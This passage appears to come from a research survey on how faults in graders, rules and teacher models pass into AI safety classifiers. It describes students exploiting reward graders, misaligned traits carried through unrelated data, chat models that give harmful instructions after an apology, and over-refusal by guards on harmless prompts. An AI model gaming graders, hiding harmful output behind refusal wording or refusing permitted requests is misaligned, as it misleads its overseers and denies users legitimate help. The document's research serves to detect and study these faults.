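Such exposure doesn't always do this much damage. OpenAI also accidentally let graders read the reasoning in some training runs, and argued that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with that analysis and notes that Anthropic had made the same mistake with several models. The effect may depend on whether the reasoning contains something the grader penalises.

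### Limiting exploitation

Judging by the results above, a stronger grader helps a great deal. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, it also reduced the loss of overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 on medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 on science. But a stronger grader costs more to run, which matters when it has to read every response in training. Yang and colleagues report that their stronger judge costs 20 times as much as the training grader. A better grader also does not address harms that the rules leave out.

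Stopping training earlier limits the damage from both kinds of fault, but the developer has to know when to stop. The training score doesn't show when that is, because it keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a test that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the student's instructions, collect its responses, and measure how much less likely the student would be to write them without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the student learns the criteria. It stopped shrinking within 100 training steps of the point where the frontier judges' scores peaked.

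But those judges were applying the rubric. In the runs with the strong grader, the measure kept improving to the end, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model. A developer can therefore use the measure to detect when the student is exploiting the grader, but not when it is exploiting a gap in the rubric.

Yang and colleagues changed the reward at every step with rubric dropout, which ignores a random 30% or 50% of the criteria so that no single trick always earns a high reward. On science questions, averaged over the last third of training, the stronger judge's score for the largest model was 57.4% with half the criteria dropped and 50.4% without dropout. On medical questions, the gain was about two points. One of the smallest models gained nothing.

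Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. The science model trained without dropout peaked at 67.5%, so stopping training there would have worked better than training to the end with dropout. But finding that peak required the expensive judge.

Randomly dropping criteria works less well when some of them overlap. If three criteria test for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a group, which improved the results further. A developer would probably want to keep safety rules in force throughout training, because a student that escapes the penalty for forbidden content on half of the training steps might learn that producing it is sometimes worth the risk.

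Combining the rules with a separate signal can cover some of what the rules omit. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found that some aspects of quality fell systematically as the total rubric score rose. They used a judgment of the whole response to recover aspects that the rubric had missed. This generally produced better responses than training on a single reward or adding several rewards together.

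OpenAI's total reward also combines two signals, and each corrected some of the other's faults. Needless refusals fell by 16 percentage points when Mu and colleagues added the rules to a reward model trained on human safety ratings, but rose slightly when they used the rules alone on safety prompts.

A second signal can also make things worse. In the invented example, the propositions alone correctly score the polite refusal (2.5 points) above the disguised instructions (1.7). Adding the ordinary reward reverses this order because it gives higher scores to helpful answers of any kind. Two signals protect against exploitation only where at least one penalises the fault strongly enough to outweigh the other.

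These measures all leave the rules unchanged. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in a rubric before reinforcement learning begins. These repairs could leave the student fewer loopholes, but a student that writes many thousands of responses during training may still find others.

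## Copying a teacher model, and filtering its output with a rule

Many developers of safety classifiers start with a guard model that someone else has trained on a policy. They use this model as a teacher to label a large set of prompts, then train a smaller student model on the labels. The student isn't trained on the policy directly, so it can inherit the policy's faults only through the teacher's labels, which also contain any faults the teacher has added. Some developers also use a hand-written rule to choose which of the teacher's outputs to train on, and a mistake in that rule can leave the teacher's mistakes in the training data.

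### What the student copies

The simplest signal to copy is a hard label such as "harmful". It leaves out the teacher's confidence, since a prompt rated 51% likely to be harmful gets the same label as one rated 99%. A developer who has the teacher's probabilities can train the student to match those instead. When the teacher is a chat model, the student usually learns to reproduce its written answers word by word, which can transfer phrasing and habits along with decisions.

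If some prompts also have human labels, the developer can combine them with the teacher's probabilities:

training loss = (1 − α) × mismatch with the human label + α × mismatch with the teacher

The weight α sets how much the teacher counts. A student that minimised this loss perfectly would output a weighted average of the teacher's probability and the human label. Suppose the teacher gives a veiled threat a 10% probability of being harmful, and a human has labelled it harmful. With α at 0.5, the student's target is 55%, which is enough to flag the threat at a threshold of 50%. With α at 0.9, the target is 19%, so the student learns to miss the threat even though its training data include the correct label.

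Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *PCoreSet*, prove a more general version of this for classifiers. They noticed that their teachers' predictions fell into a few clusters and left much of the range of possible predictions empty. If every prediction lies within a distance *r* of its cluster's centre, and the student comes within ε of the weighted average, then the student's predictions also form clusters, with a radius of α*r* + ε. In other words, a student that copies its teacher closely will share its strengths as well as its faults. With few human labels to learn from, students in the experiments did much better with a teacher than without one. *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation* (2026) reaches a related conclusion using a model from statistical physics, in which a teacher that is bad at telling hazardous requests from ordinary ones limits how safe and how reliable its student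 can become.

In practice, students often copy less than these results might suggest. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained more than 4,000 small image, audio and text models, and the teacher's influence was often marginal. The largest improvements in accuracy frequently came from a control that replaced the teacher's probabilities with uniform ones, which contain no information about the input. So distillation may improve a student mainly because softer targets discourage overconfidence, rather than because the student learns what the teacher knows.

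In the cases where students did copy their teachers, distillation raised their agreement more on inputs the teacher got wrong than on inputs it got right, and the difference grew with α.

Part of this difference may arise because agreement with the teacher has less room to rise on inputs the teacher gets right. For example, if models trained without the teacher already agree with it on 95% of the inputs it gets right but only 40% of those it gets wrong, distillation can raise agreement by at most 5 percentage points on the first group and 60 on the second. Whatever the cause, a developer who gives the teacher more weight should expect more of its mistakes to carry over.

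A student can also outperform its teacher if it averages out inconsistent errors, as the students trained on randomly flipped labels did, or if a filter removed the teacher's worst outputs before training. It can do worse than its teacher if it is too small to represent the teacher's behavior, or if the new training damages abilities it already had.

### Small guards trained on Llama Guard's verdicts

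In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) set out to build a guard model that runs quickly on an ordinary processor. They had Llama Guard 3, Meta's eight-billion-parameter guard model, label about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets. They converted its hazard codes into seven categories, such as physical harm and self-harm, and trained six small student models on the labels. They then tested the teacher and students on 6,361 other prompts with labels that did not come from the teacher. Of these prompts, 600 were harmless.

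| Model | Parameters | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (teacher) | 8 billion | 73.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 (generative student) | 0.5 billion | 70.8% | 3.8% |
| DistilBERT (classifier student) | 66 million | 77.1% | 10.3% |

The generative student generates its verdict as text, while DistilBERT outputs a separate probability for each category. Neither is clearly better than the teacher. The generative student missed 163 more harmful prompts than the teacher and flagged six fewer harmless ones, a difference too small to mean much. DistilBERT caught 201 more harmful prompts than the teacher but flagged 33 more harmless ones. Every model used the same fixed threshold, so these differences may partly reflect how readily each model flags any prompt.

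DistilBERT's extra false flags could matter a lot in practice, because most traffic is harmless. If 1,000 of 100,000 prompts were harmful, DistilBERT would catch about 35 more of them than the teacher and wrongly flag about 5,400 more harmless prompts. The 5,400 figure is probably too high, because many of the harmless test prompts were designed to resemble harmful ones.

The simplest student, which works from counts of words and short strings of letters, flagged 151 of the harmless prompts (25.2%), while its teacher, Llama Guard, flagged 29. At least 122 of the student's false flags were therefore on prompts that the teacher had correctly passed. The student learned a cruder policy than its teacher's because these counts were its only input, and its over-sensitivity to words did not come from Llama Guard's mistakes.

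For the other students, the totals don't show how many errors came from the teacher. The generative student missed 1,683 harmful prompts and the teacher missed 1,520, but these two sets of prompts could overlap almost completely or much less.

Llama Guard, the teacher, almost always names a single category, even though a request for help committing fraud with stolen personal details arguably belongs in two. Of 25,997 harmful labels in the main part of the training data, only 13 named two categories. The generative student never named more than one. DistilBERT and the other neural students with a separate output for each category named two or three in 4.5% to 8.2% of their harmful verdicts, because several outputs can cross the threshold together. Whether a student copied the teacher's use of single categories therefore depended on the student's design. No test prompt has two labels, so the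 test can't show whether the extra categories were correct.

### Two blind spots that the developers overrode

Cruz Filho and colleagues noticed two blind spots in the teacher, Llama Guard, because they already knew what some of the datasets contained. One dataset consisted of synthetic documents full of personal information, which Llama Guard often failed to flag as sensitive. The researchers added that label to all 1,711 documents.

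The other blind spot appeared in two collections of harmful requests written to test chat models, where Llama Guard marked some requests safe. The researchers replaced about 140 of these labels with harmful labels from a smaller version of Llama Guard, then used the datasets' own labels for 11 more. They dropped the remaining 90 requests.

To test whether these overrides mattered, Cruz Filho and colleagues trained one of the least compute-intensive students, a small neural network, with and without them. With the overrides, it caught 48.7% of harmful prompts and flagged 16.7% of harmless ones, compared with 47.8% and 17.3% without them. They ran each version only once and treat the difference as noise.

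This is weak evidence that the blind spots were harmless. The overrides affected at most about 1,950 of some 75,000 training examples, and the test averaged over every kind of harm. A student model could have improved a lot at spotting personal information without changing the average by more than a point. Measuring that category separately over several training runs would have been a fairer test.

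The teacher and all the students also caught only about 14% of the prompts in the "harmful advice" category, usually marking the rest safe or assigning them to a different kind of crime. Cruz Filho and colleagues blame the category's definition, because models of very different sizes and designs failed in the same way. But the students all learned from the same teacher, so they could have inherited the failure from it.

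The category's definition could also have caused the inherited gap. Like a public standard for AI hazards, the category covers professional advice, but it also includes other harms delivered as advice. Llama Guard apparently had no code for these other harms, so converting its codes into the new categories could not have produced labels for them. This mismatch between the two policies would have left a gap even if Llama Guard had applied its own policy perfectly. Training a student on human labels for this category would help to distinguish between the explanations.

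### When the student ends up worse

A student model may not inherit its teacher's resistance to misleading cues. For instance, a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another may learn to answer "yes" whenever the two share many words. Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, trained teachers on text and image tasks with "debiasing" methods, which discourage such shortcuts, then distilled them into smaller students. On average, the students scored 5.1 points below their teachers on ordinary test data and 7.3 points below on data where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

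Cheng and colleagues conclude that students often rely more on misleading cues than their teachers do. A comparison in the same paper suggests that much of this comes from the students' size, because small models trained with the same methods but without a teacher did about as well on the misleading data as the distilled ones. Distillation raised accuracy on ordinary data but not on misleading data, so the gap between the two widened.

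Larger teachers did not reliably help either, and some students got cases right that their teachers got wrong. Improving the training data reduced the loss on misleading data from 7.3 points to 5.4. This suggests that a small guard model may still rely on keywords after copying a teacher that understands context.

Safety training can also make a model less safe even when the teacher rarely gives unsafe answers. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher, having it answer about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages. They fine-tuned three open chat models on its answers, then tested them on 3,150 other jailbreak prompts, with GPT-4o judging the responses. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test prompts.

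| Student | Unsafe answers before training | After training on all the answers | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Repeated training runs confirmed the increases for Gemma and Qwen, but the small increase for Llama was within the normal variation between runs. Larger models from the same three families also became less safe, by 0.9 to 8.4 percentage points.

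Zhang and colleagues suggest that distillation amplified the teacher's weaknesses. That can't explain most of Gemma's failures. Gemma gave about 680 unsafe answers and the teacher gave about 100, so even if Gemma failed on every prompt that the teacher failed on, roughly 580 of its failures were on prompts that the teacher had handled safely.

They also suggest that fine-tuning erased some of the students' earlier safety training. The students' scores on school mathematics problems fell by 5 to 8 points, which would fit that explanation but doesn't prove that safety declined in the same way.

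A third explanation is that a strong model can engage safely with sensitive requests, but a weaker student trained on its answers may learn to engage without learning where to stop. Another model classed 57% of the teacher's answers as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" responses, which discuss a sensitive subject or handle an unsafe role-play without giving anything harmful.

Training only on simple refusals made Llama and Qwen safer than they were at the start, and it reduced the damage to Gemma. The boundary responses therefore seem to have contributed to the damage, but removing them also left a much smaller training set, so the experiment doesn't isolate their effect. The test prompts also couldn't show whether the students had begun to refuse harmless requests, as Xue and colleagues' model did after training on refusals alone.

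### Traits passed through unrelated data

Some of what a student learns from a teacher may be invisible in the training data. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a teacher model that was told to prefer owls and to write sequences of numbers. After training on the numbers, a student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. In another experiment, the teacher had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. A student trained on that teacher's numbers gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, even though numbers with sinister associations had been removed.

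The effect appeared only when teacher and student came from the same or a closely matched base model. Cloud and colleagues prove that if two networks start out identical and the teacher takes one small training step, a small step by the student towards imitating the teacher, on any data, will almost always also improve the student on the teacher's objective. A keyword list can't pass on traits this way, because it isn't a network and has no starting point in common with the student. The risk might be greater when a developer distils a chat model into a guard built on the same base model.

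The robustness of the effect is less clear. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues studied it in open models fine-tuned with LoRA, a common method that trains a small adapter and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect's strength depended on the adapter's size, and the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model. It also usually faded when the system prompt in the test differed from the one in training. They could not check the OpenAI models behind Cloud and colleagues' main results, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

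More data can strengthen the effect. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained students on unrelated data from a teacher prompted to be evil. The rate of unsafe answers rose from 10.7% with 10,000 examples to 33.7% with 40,000, compared with 2.0% in a control model. A small trial might therefore miss a trait that appears at full scale. The students were trained with LoRA, so the results don't show whether the effect occurs with other kinds of training.

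### A rule that accepts floating objects

None of these studies traces a hand-written rule's blind spot into a student model. *What to Practice and What to Trust* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does so with image generators. The rule there checks whether a picture matches its prompt, such as one asking for a cup on top of a book. Software draws a box around each object, and the picture passes if the centre of the cup's box is far enough above the centre of the book's, even if the cup is floating in mid-air.

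The teacher was a version of the open image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that had been trained by reinforcement learning with this kind of rule as the reward. To test contact, Wang and colleagues used 200 prompts and had another AI model judge whether one object was on top of the other. The original generator scored 94.0 and the teacher 77.3. The teacher probably scored lower because the rule rewarded a floating object as much as a resting one, and it had learned to exploit that blind spot.

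The students started as copies of the original generator, so they could already draw objects in contact. The researchers fine-tuned each one on 1,000 of the teacher's pictures.

The box rule was a useful filter for other skills. On a test of positions and counts, students trained on the teacher's first picture for each prompt scored 84.8, close to the teacher's 85.4. The researchers then had the teacher generate up to 32 pictures per prompt and kept the first one that passed the rule. Students trained on these pictures scored 90.5. The rule had removed many pictures with wrong counts or positions, so the students learned from better pictures than the teacher usually produces.

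To isolate the rule's blind spot, the researchers added 119 "on top of" prompts to the training set in place of other position prompts. They varied only the pictures for these prompts and kept the other 881 the same. The pictures came from either the teacher or the original generator, and had to pass either the box rule or a stricter filter. A picture passed the stricter filter only if the software found both objects in it and Gemini, a Google model, confirmed that they touched. The table gives the students' contact scores.

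| Source of the 119 pictures | Box rule | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 84.2 | 89.9 |
| Original generator | 95.3 | 95.1 |

The choice of filter made almost no difference with the original generator's pictures, but the box rule lowered the score by 5.7 points with the teacher's. Gemini checked the 119 teacher pictures that the box rule had accepted and classified 40 of them as floating.

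Even with the stricter filter, students trained on the teacher's pictures scored about five points lower than students trained on pictures from the original generator. The training sets differed only in those 119 pictures, so they must account for the gap. Gemini may have missed some floating objects, or the teacher's pictures may have differed in subtler ways.

The researchers next replaced some of the pictures that had passed the stricter filter with floating ones that the box rule accepted.

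| Floating pictures added | Share of all 1,000 training pictures | Contact | Positions and counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 89.9 | 90.8 |
| 33 | 3.3% | 84.1 | 91.3 |
| 65 | 6.5% | 81.8 | 91.1 |
| 98 | 9.8% | 76.1 | 89.8 |

Contact accuracy fell at every step in all three training runs. With 98 floating pictures, the students did slightly worse than the teacher whose fault they were copying. The results agree with the earlier comparison, in which the box rule let through 40 floating pictures and the students scored 84.2, close to their score here with 33 added.

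This is strong evidence that the floating pictures caused the decline, because the researchers varied the share of floating pictures while keeping the prompts, the total number of pictures and the training method fixed. They also repeated the filter comparison with Sana, a student that shares no major component with the teacher, and the stricter filter raised Sana's contact score from 75.3 to 82.6. A hidden signal that depends on a shared base model is unlikely to explain that increase, so the students were probably learning from what the pictures showed.

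The box rule did no harm when the teacher lacked the fault. Qwen-Image, a generator from a different family, scored 99.0 on contact. Its students scored 96.7 when the researchers filtered its pictures with the box rule and 95.3 when they used its first drafts. A filter's blind spot matters only if the teacher makes the mistakes that the filter can't detect. Training the teacher to satisfy the same rule makes those mistakes much more likely.

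No person rated any of the study's pictures, and most of the contact experiments used only three training runs. The stricter filter produced a similar gain, 5.2 points, when a second judge model scored the pictures. The judge didn't simply favour pictures chosen by another AI system, since the stricter filter brought no gain with the original generator's pictures. The researchers examined only one relation closely, although in a small check of "below", 13 of the 57 pictures the rule accepted were wrong.

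### How far this applies to safety rules

Developers of chat models can easily follow the same steps. They might use an automatic check to reward one model, then use the same check to select that model's answers as training data for another. If the first model has learned to apologise and then give harmful instructions, a check that detects only the apology would pass those answers, and the second model would train on them as examples of good refusals.

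A chat model wouldn't necessarily learn the fault as thoroughly as the image students did. The 98 floating pictures were less than a tenth of the training set, but they were 82% of the examples of "on top of", so the students saw few correct ones. A chat model may see many genuine refusals of similar requests, which would counteract the fault. The researchers also deliberately picked floating pictures for the larger doses. When the box rule alone determined how many got through, they made up about a third of the "on top of" examples, and the damage was closer to six points than fourteen.

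On the other hand, a safety fault may be harder for a filter to catch. You can usually see from a picture whether a cup touches a book, and a general-purpose model could fix most of the filtering errors by checking. But it is often a matter of judgement whether an answer gives useful help to someone planning a crime, and a stricter filter might have the same blind spot as the first.

The override test on Llama Guard's labels may have missed the effect of a narrow blind spot, because it used scores averaged over all kinds of harm. In the image study, the general score for positions and counts never moved by more than about a point, even when contact accuracy had fallen by 13.8 points.

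## Testing a finished model for inherited faults

A test for inherited faults has to focus on cases that the seed rules handle badly, because an average score can hide a narrow fault.

### Dividing a gold set by the rules' verdicts

To find those cases, the developer needs a gold set of prompts that people label without seeing what the rules or the teacher decided. The labeling standard should describe the harm to prevent, such as helping someone injure another person, rather than repeat the wording of the rules. Otherwise the labels may share the rules' mistakes, which is the problem with the corrected benchmark labels in *HaloGuard 1.0*. The study of small guards trained on Llama Guard's verdicts at least used test labels that did not come from the teacher.

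The developer then runs the seed rules on the gold set and sorts the prompts into those the rules label correctly, those they label wrongly and those they don't cover. The student's error rate on the first group is its rate of new errors, and its error rate on the second is its rate of repeated errors. The third group shows how the student handles gaps in the rules' coverage. This group should stay separate even if the developer labelled every unmatched prompt harmless for training, because a wrong label there comes from that default and not from a rule that someone could correct.

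To allow for prompts that any model would find hard, the developer trains a second student from the same base model, on the same prompts and with the same settings, but with clean labels. Suppose the gold set has 200 prompts in each part and the two students have these error rates:

| Part of the gold set | Student trained on the rules' labels | Student trained on clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| Rules right | 4% | 5% |
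| Rules wrong | 70% | 25% |
| Rules silent | 40% | 15% |

The first student repeats 70% of the rules' mistakes. The second, which was trained without the rules' labels, still makes 25% of them, so only the difference of 45 percentage points is evidence of inheritance. With 200 prompts, that difference could be off by about nine points in either direction by chance.

Clean labels for a whole training set are expensive, so a developer could label a random tenth of it and train both students on that tenth. However, a student may copy more or fewer mistakes when it has less data. If the training examples came from a constitution, relabelling isn't enough, because the examples the constitution failed to produce would still be missing. The second student has to learn from examples generated with a corrected constitution.

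The gold set also has to be separate from the training data. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) keeps each prompt on the same side of the split as its rewrites and near-duplicates. Testing on a different public dataset may not be enough, because safety datasets can overlap. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) found that about 10% of the test prompts in AEGIS 2.0 shared at least 90% of their words with a training prompt in WildGuardMix.

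### Why agreement with the rules is a poor substitute

A student model tested against the rules' own labels gets credit for copying their mistakes. If the rules have an error rate *e*, a perfect student agrees with them on only a fraction 1 − *e* of the prompts, so a higher score means the student shares some of the rules' mistakes. The developer can't recognise such a score without knowing *e*, and estimating *e* requires a gold set of correctly labelled prompts.

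The same applies when the teacher is a model. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model for decisions such as routing court documents to the right office. A first version matched the decisions of the language model already in use on 91% of held-out documents. That agreement rate is useful to know before replacing the language model, but it doesn't measure accuracy.

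Islam and Surdeanu checked a student model against independent labels and found that it can outperform its teacher. Their guard, LEG, learned to mark the words that make a prompt unsafe from labels made by GPT-4o mini. For the test, one human expert marked the unsafe words in 50 prompts from each of three test sets. On F1, a score that falls when a model marks safe words or misses unsafe ones, the larger student beat its teacher by 66 to 53 on one set and 58 to 55 on another, and roughly tied on the third.

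However, GPT-4o mini answered one plain question per prompt in this comparison. For the training labels, Islam and Surdeanu had asked it two questions with opposite assumptions and kept only consistent answers. The student's training labels may therefore have been better than the answers it was compared with. Running the labelling procedure on the gold set would have shown whether they were.

### Harmless prompts with alarming words

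*XSTest*, the test by Röttger and colleagues that includes the Python question, is now of little use for testing leading chat models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists scores from 0.95 to 0.99 out of 1 for six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) found that six production models refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of the *XSTest* prompts in August 2026.

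A good *XSTest* score is weak evidence that a model catches threats. Grok 4 scored 0.97 on it but 0.40 on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests. *XSTest*'s prompts have also been public since 2023, and some developers now train on them. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour*, for example, includes 103 of the harmless prompts in its training data.

OR-Bench applies the same idea on a larger scale. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page describes a full collection of about 80,000 prompts and a separate set of toxic prompts, which exposes models that answer everything. Jordan recorded refusal rates from 6.2% to 32.8% on the hardest harmless prompts. For Claude Opus 5, a separate classifier run by the provider blocked another 17.4%, so a tester who counted every failed request as a refusal would have wrongly attributed the classifier's blocks to the chat model.

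Guard models vary even more. On the same hard prompts, *Exstill* (2026) reports false-flag rates of 10.6% for Llama Guard 4, 73% to 82% for two versions of Qwen3Guard and 90.5% for gpt-oss-safeguard. The paper's own two guards flagged 7.2% and 14.9%. Some of this variation may come from differences in policy, because the prompts are harmless by the benchmark's labels and a guard could be correctly applying a stricter rule. A developer who uses OR-Bench to look for inherited faults should check that its labels match the intended policy.

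Training data can greatly affect how often a classifier flags harmless prompts. Islam and Surdeanu trained the same 86-million-parameter classifier on three datasets and tested it on *XSTest*. It flagged 38.8% of the harmless prompts after training on AEGIS 2.0, 12.4% after ToxicChat and 5.6% after WildGuardMix. The datasets differ in size, content and labels, and any of these could be responsible for the gap.

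A more direct test for reliance on words is to vary how many suspicious phrases a prompt contains. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) uses harmless prompts with one, two or three phrases typical of prompt injection, which is text meant to override a model's instructions. The Granite guard flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one phrase and 10.6% of those with three. Llama Guard 4's rate rose from zero to 2.7%. These numbers are small (2.7% is three prompts), but a steady rise would be hard to explain if the guard's decisions depended only on what the user wanted.

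A developer can also write new test prompts. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to replace one or two words in ordinary instructions with violent- or criminal-sounding ones. Without the two-word limit, Claude added too many violent words or changed the user's request.

### Changing the intent or only the wording

Paired prompts like those used to train HaloGuard can also test a finished model. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built 115 sets of prompts, each with a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious request for the same underlying task. They count a set as safe only if a model answers all three requests safely. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 answered whole sets safely more often.

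Each set also has a group of four paraphrases of the ambiguous request. Averaged over 20 models, 53% of these groups drew only safe answers, 21% only unsafe ones and 25% a mixture. The mixed groups suggest brittleness, because the meaning stayed the same while the outcome changed. The consistently unsafe groups look more like a blind spot, and rewording alone would not have exposed them. Some of the mixed results may come from the grader, though. On ambiguous requests, its harm ratings differed from the human average by 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.56 for a single human.

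Uppaal and colleagues also tried to find out why models gave unsafe answers. They showed each model the request again and asked whether it called for a full answer, a limited one or a refusal. A model that chose a full answer had not recognised the risk, while one that chose a limited answer or a refusal had recognised it but failed to act on it. GPT-5.4's failures were more often of the second kind. A missing rule would probably lead to more failures of recognition, but the study did not test this.

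Rewording also shows how much a refusal depends on familiar phrasing. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* reports a median refusal rate of 94% on harmful requests similar to the training data and 65% after surface rewording. Translating requests tests for uneven language coverage, such as HaloGuard's false flags in Indic languages. After rewording or translating a request, the tester has to confirm that its meaning hasn't changed.

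### Whether surface features give the label away

If every harmful prompt in a test set contains a violent word and no harmless one does, a keyword filter will get a perfect score. The shortcut check in *Narrow Decision Models* tests synthetic training data for this kind of problem, and it would work equally well on a gold set.

The check trains a simple classifier on surface features alone, such as a document's length, its metadata or the presence of a phrase. This classifier should not predict the label better than chance. To measure chance performance, the tester repeatedly shuffles the labels and retrains the classifier, which gives the range of scores it can reach when there is nothing to learn. The tester also plants a feature that predicts the label. If the check misses this feature, the tester cannot rely on a clean result.

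Some surface features are legitimate evidence. In the court documents, whether an institution is a party to the case helps decide whether the document concerns it. Antunes and colleagues allow such a feature only for the label it helps decide, then test whether the remaining metadata can separate documents with the same value of that feature. If the metadata can't but the text can, a model has to use the text to separate them.

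The check would have caught a real fault in training data for guard models. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) audited such data and found that responses with refusal wording almost always had the label "unharmful". A guard trained on this data can learn to treat a response as safe because it contains an apology, whatever comes after it.

The check necessarily fails for a keyword rule because the keyword determines the label. The check is more informative on the gold set, where it shows whether the test can distinguish a student that responds to the meaning of a request from one that counts words.

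### Models compared with the rules they state

Outsiders often don't have the seed rules, so they can't run them on a gold set. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) instead asked four models to state their rules and checked whether they followed them. The audit, from April 2026, covers 45 categories of harm and 47,496 observations.

For each category, Mittal asked each model when it refuses, what exceptions it makes and whether the framing of a request matters. A judge model then classified the stated rule, for instance as absolute or conditional. In separate conversations, Mittal gave the models 450 harmful prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, 9,000 altered versions of those prompts (including translations and misspellings), and prompts from *XSTest* and OR-Bench. The consistency score is the share of testable responses that match the stated rule, averaged over categories.

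| Model | Consistency | Original harmful prompts refused | Altered versions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.80 | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.29 | 66% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.25 | 56% | 19% |

Most violations came from models that claimed to refuse without exception and then answered. DeepSeek said it would refuse all requests for religious proselytising, but it complied with all ten original prompts in that category, one of which asked for a Facebook post promoting Hinduism. The post was harmless, so the stated rule seems to be at fault. The four models stated the same type of rule in only five of the 45 categories, and o4-mini gave no testable rule for 13.

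Part of o4-mini's high score comes from how often it refused, including on every OR-Bench prompt, and the audit counts requests blocked by Microsoft's content filter as refusals. The audit may also overstate the fall in refusals on altered prompts. Mittal classified a substantial response as an answer if it contained none of 48 refusal phrases, and the published examples of those phrases are all in English. If the list has no translations, the audit has the same blind spot as a keyword rule and would count a long refusal in Chinese as an answer.

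The totals are also hard to reconcile. At a 23% refusal rate, GPT-4.1 would have answered almost 7,000 of the 9,000 altered prompts, yet the audit counts only 1,879 violations for it. Many responses may be missing, since the refusal rates cover only valid ones.

Even so, the gaps are large enough to suggest that asking a model about its policy is a poor way to learn what it will do. The audit compares neither the models' statements nor their behaviour with the rules used in training, so DeepSeek's stated ban on proselytising may never have appeared in its developer's policy. Mittal acknowledges that the audit measures declared policies and suggests extending it to models with explicit constitutions. A developer who has the seed rules could run the audit with those instead of the model's stated rules.

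### How many test cases are enough

A fault that occurs in 2% of cases of some kind can easily escape a small test. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent cases is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. For a 95% chance, *n* has to be at least

ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

which means 149 cases. SORRY-Bench has ten original prompts per category, and ten cases give only an 18% chance.

A model that passes all 300 cases in a test could still have a failure rate of about 1%. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in 300 cases is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is still 5% when *p* is about 1%. Dividing three by the number of cases gives a quick estimate of this upper limit on the failure rate.

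These numbers apply separately to each kind of case, so 149 explicit threats don't help to test veiled ones. They also hold only if the cases are independent, so 30 prompts with 10 paraphrases each provide much less evidence than 300 unrelated prompts.

Sampling traffic at random is an impractical way to find rare cases. If one prompt in 10,000 is a veiled threat, finding 149 would take about 1.5 million prompts. The developer has to search for such cases or write them. To estimate an error rate for real traffic, the developer then has to weight the results by how common each kind of case is.

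### Deleting a category on purpose

The most decisive experiment is to create a blind spot deliberately. The developer deletes one category from the seed rules, repeats the whole training process and tests the new student model on that category. A second student, trained the same way with the full rules, provides the comparison. Since the developer knows what is missing, any consistent difference between the students measures how much of the gap the training passed on.

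Islam and Surdeanu published a close relative of this experiment. They removed all examples of four randomly chosen topics from WildGuardMix and retrained LEG. Because the dataset assigns topics only to unsafe prompts, their F1 scores can be converted into the share of harmful prompts caught:

| Deleted topic | Trained on all topics | Trained without the four topics |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 77% | 45% |
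| False or misleading information | 98% | 98% |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 82% | 80% |
| Violence and physical harm | 97% | 100% |

The student filled three of the four gaps almost completely, an encouraging sign that a learned policy can cover topics missing from its training data. But the remaining data still included topics similar to the deleted ones, such as a second misinformation category, hate speech and cyberattacks. A request to reproduce a copyrighted book has less in common with other harmful requests, which may be why the student did worse on copyright. An average over the four topics would have understated that failure.

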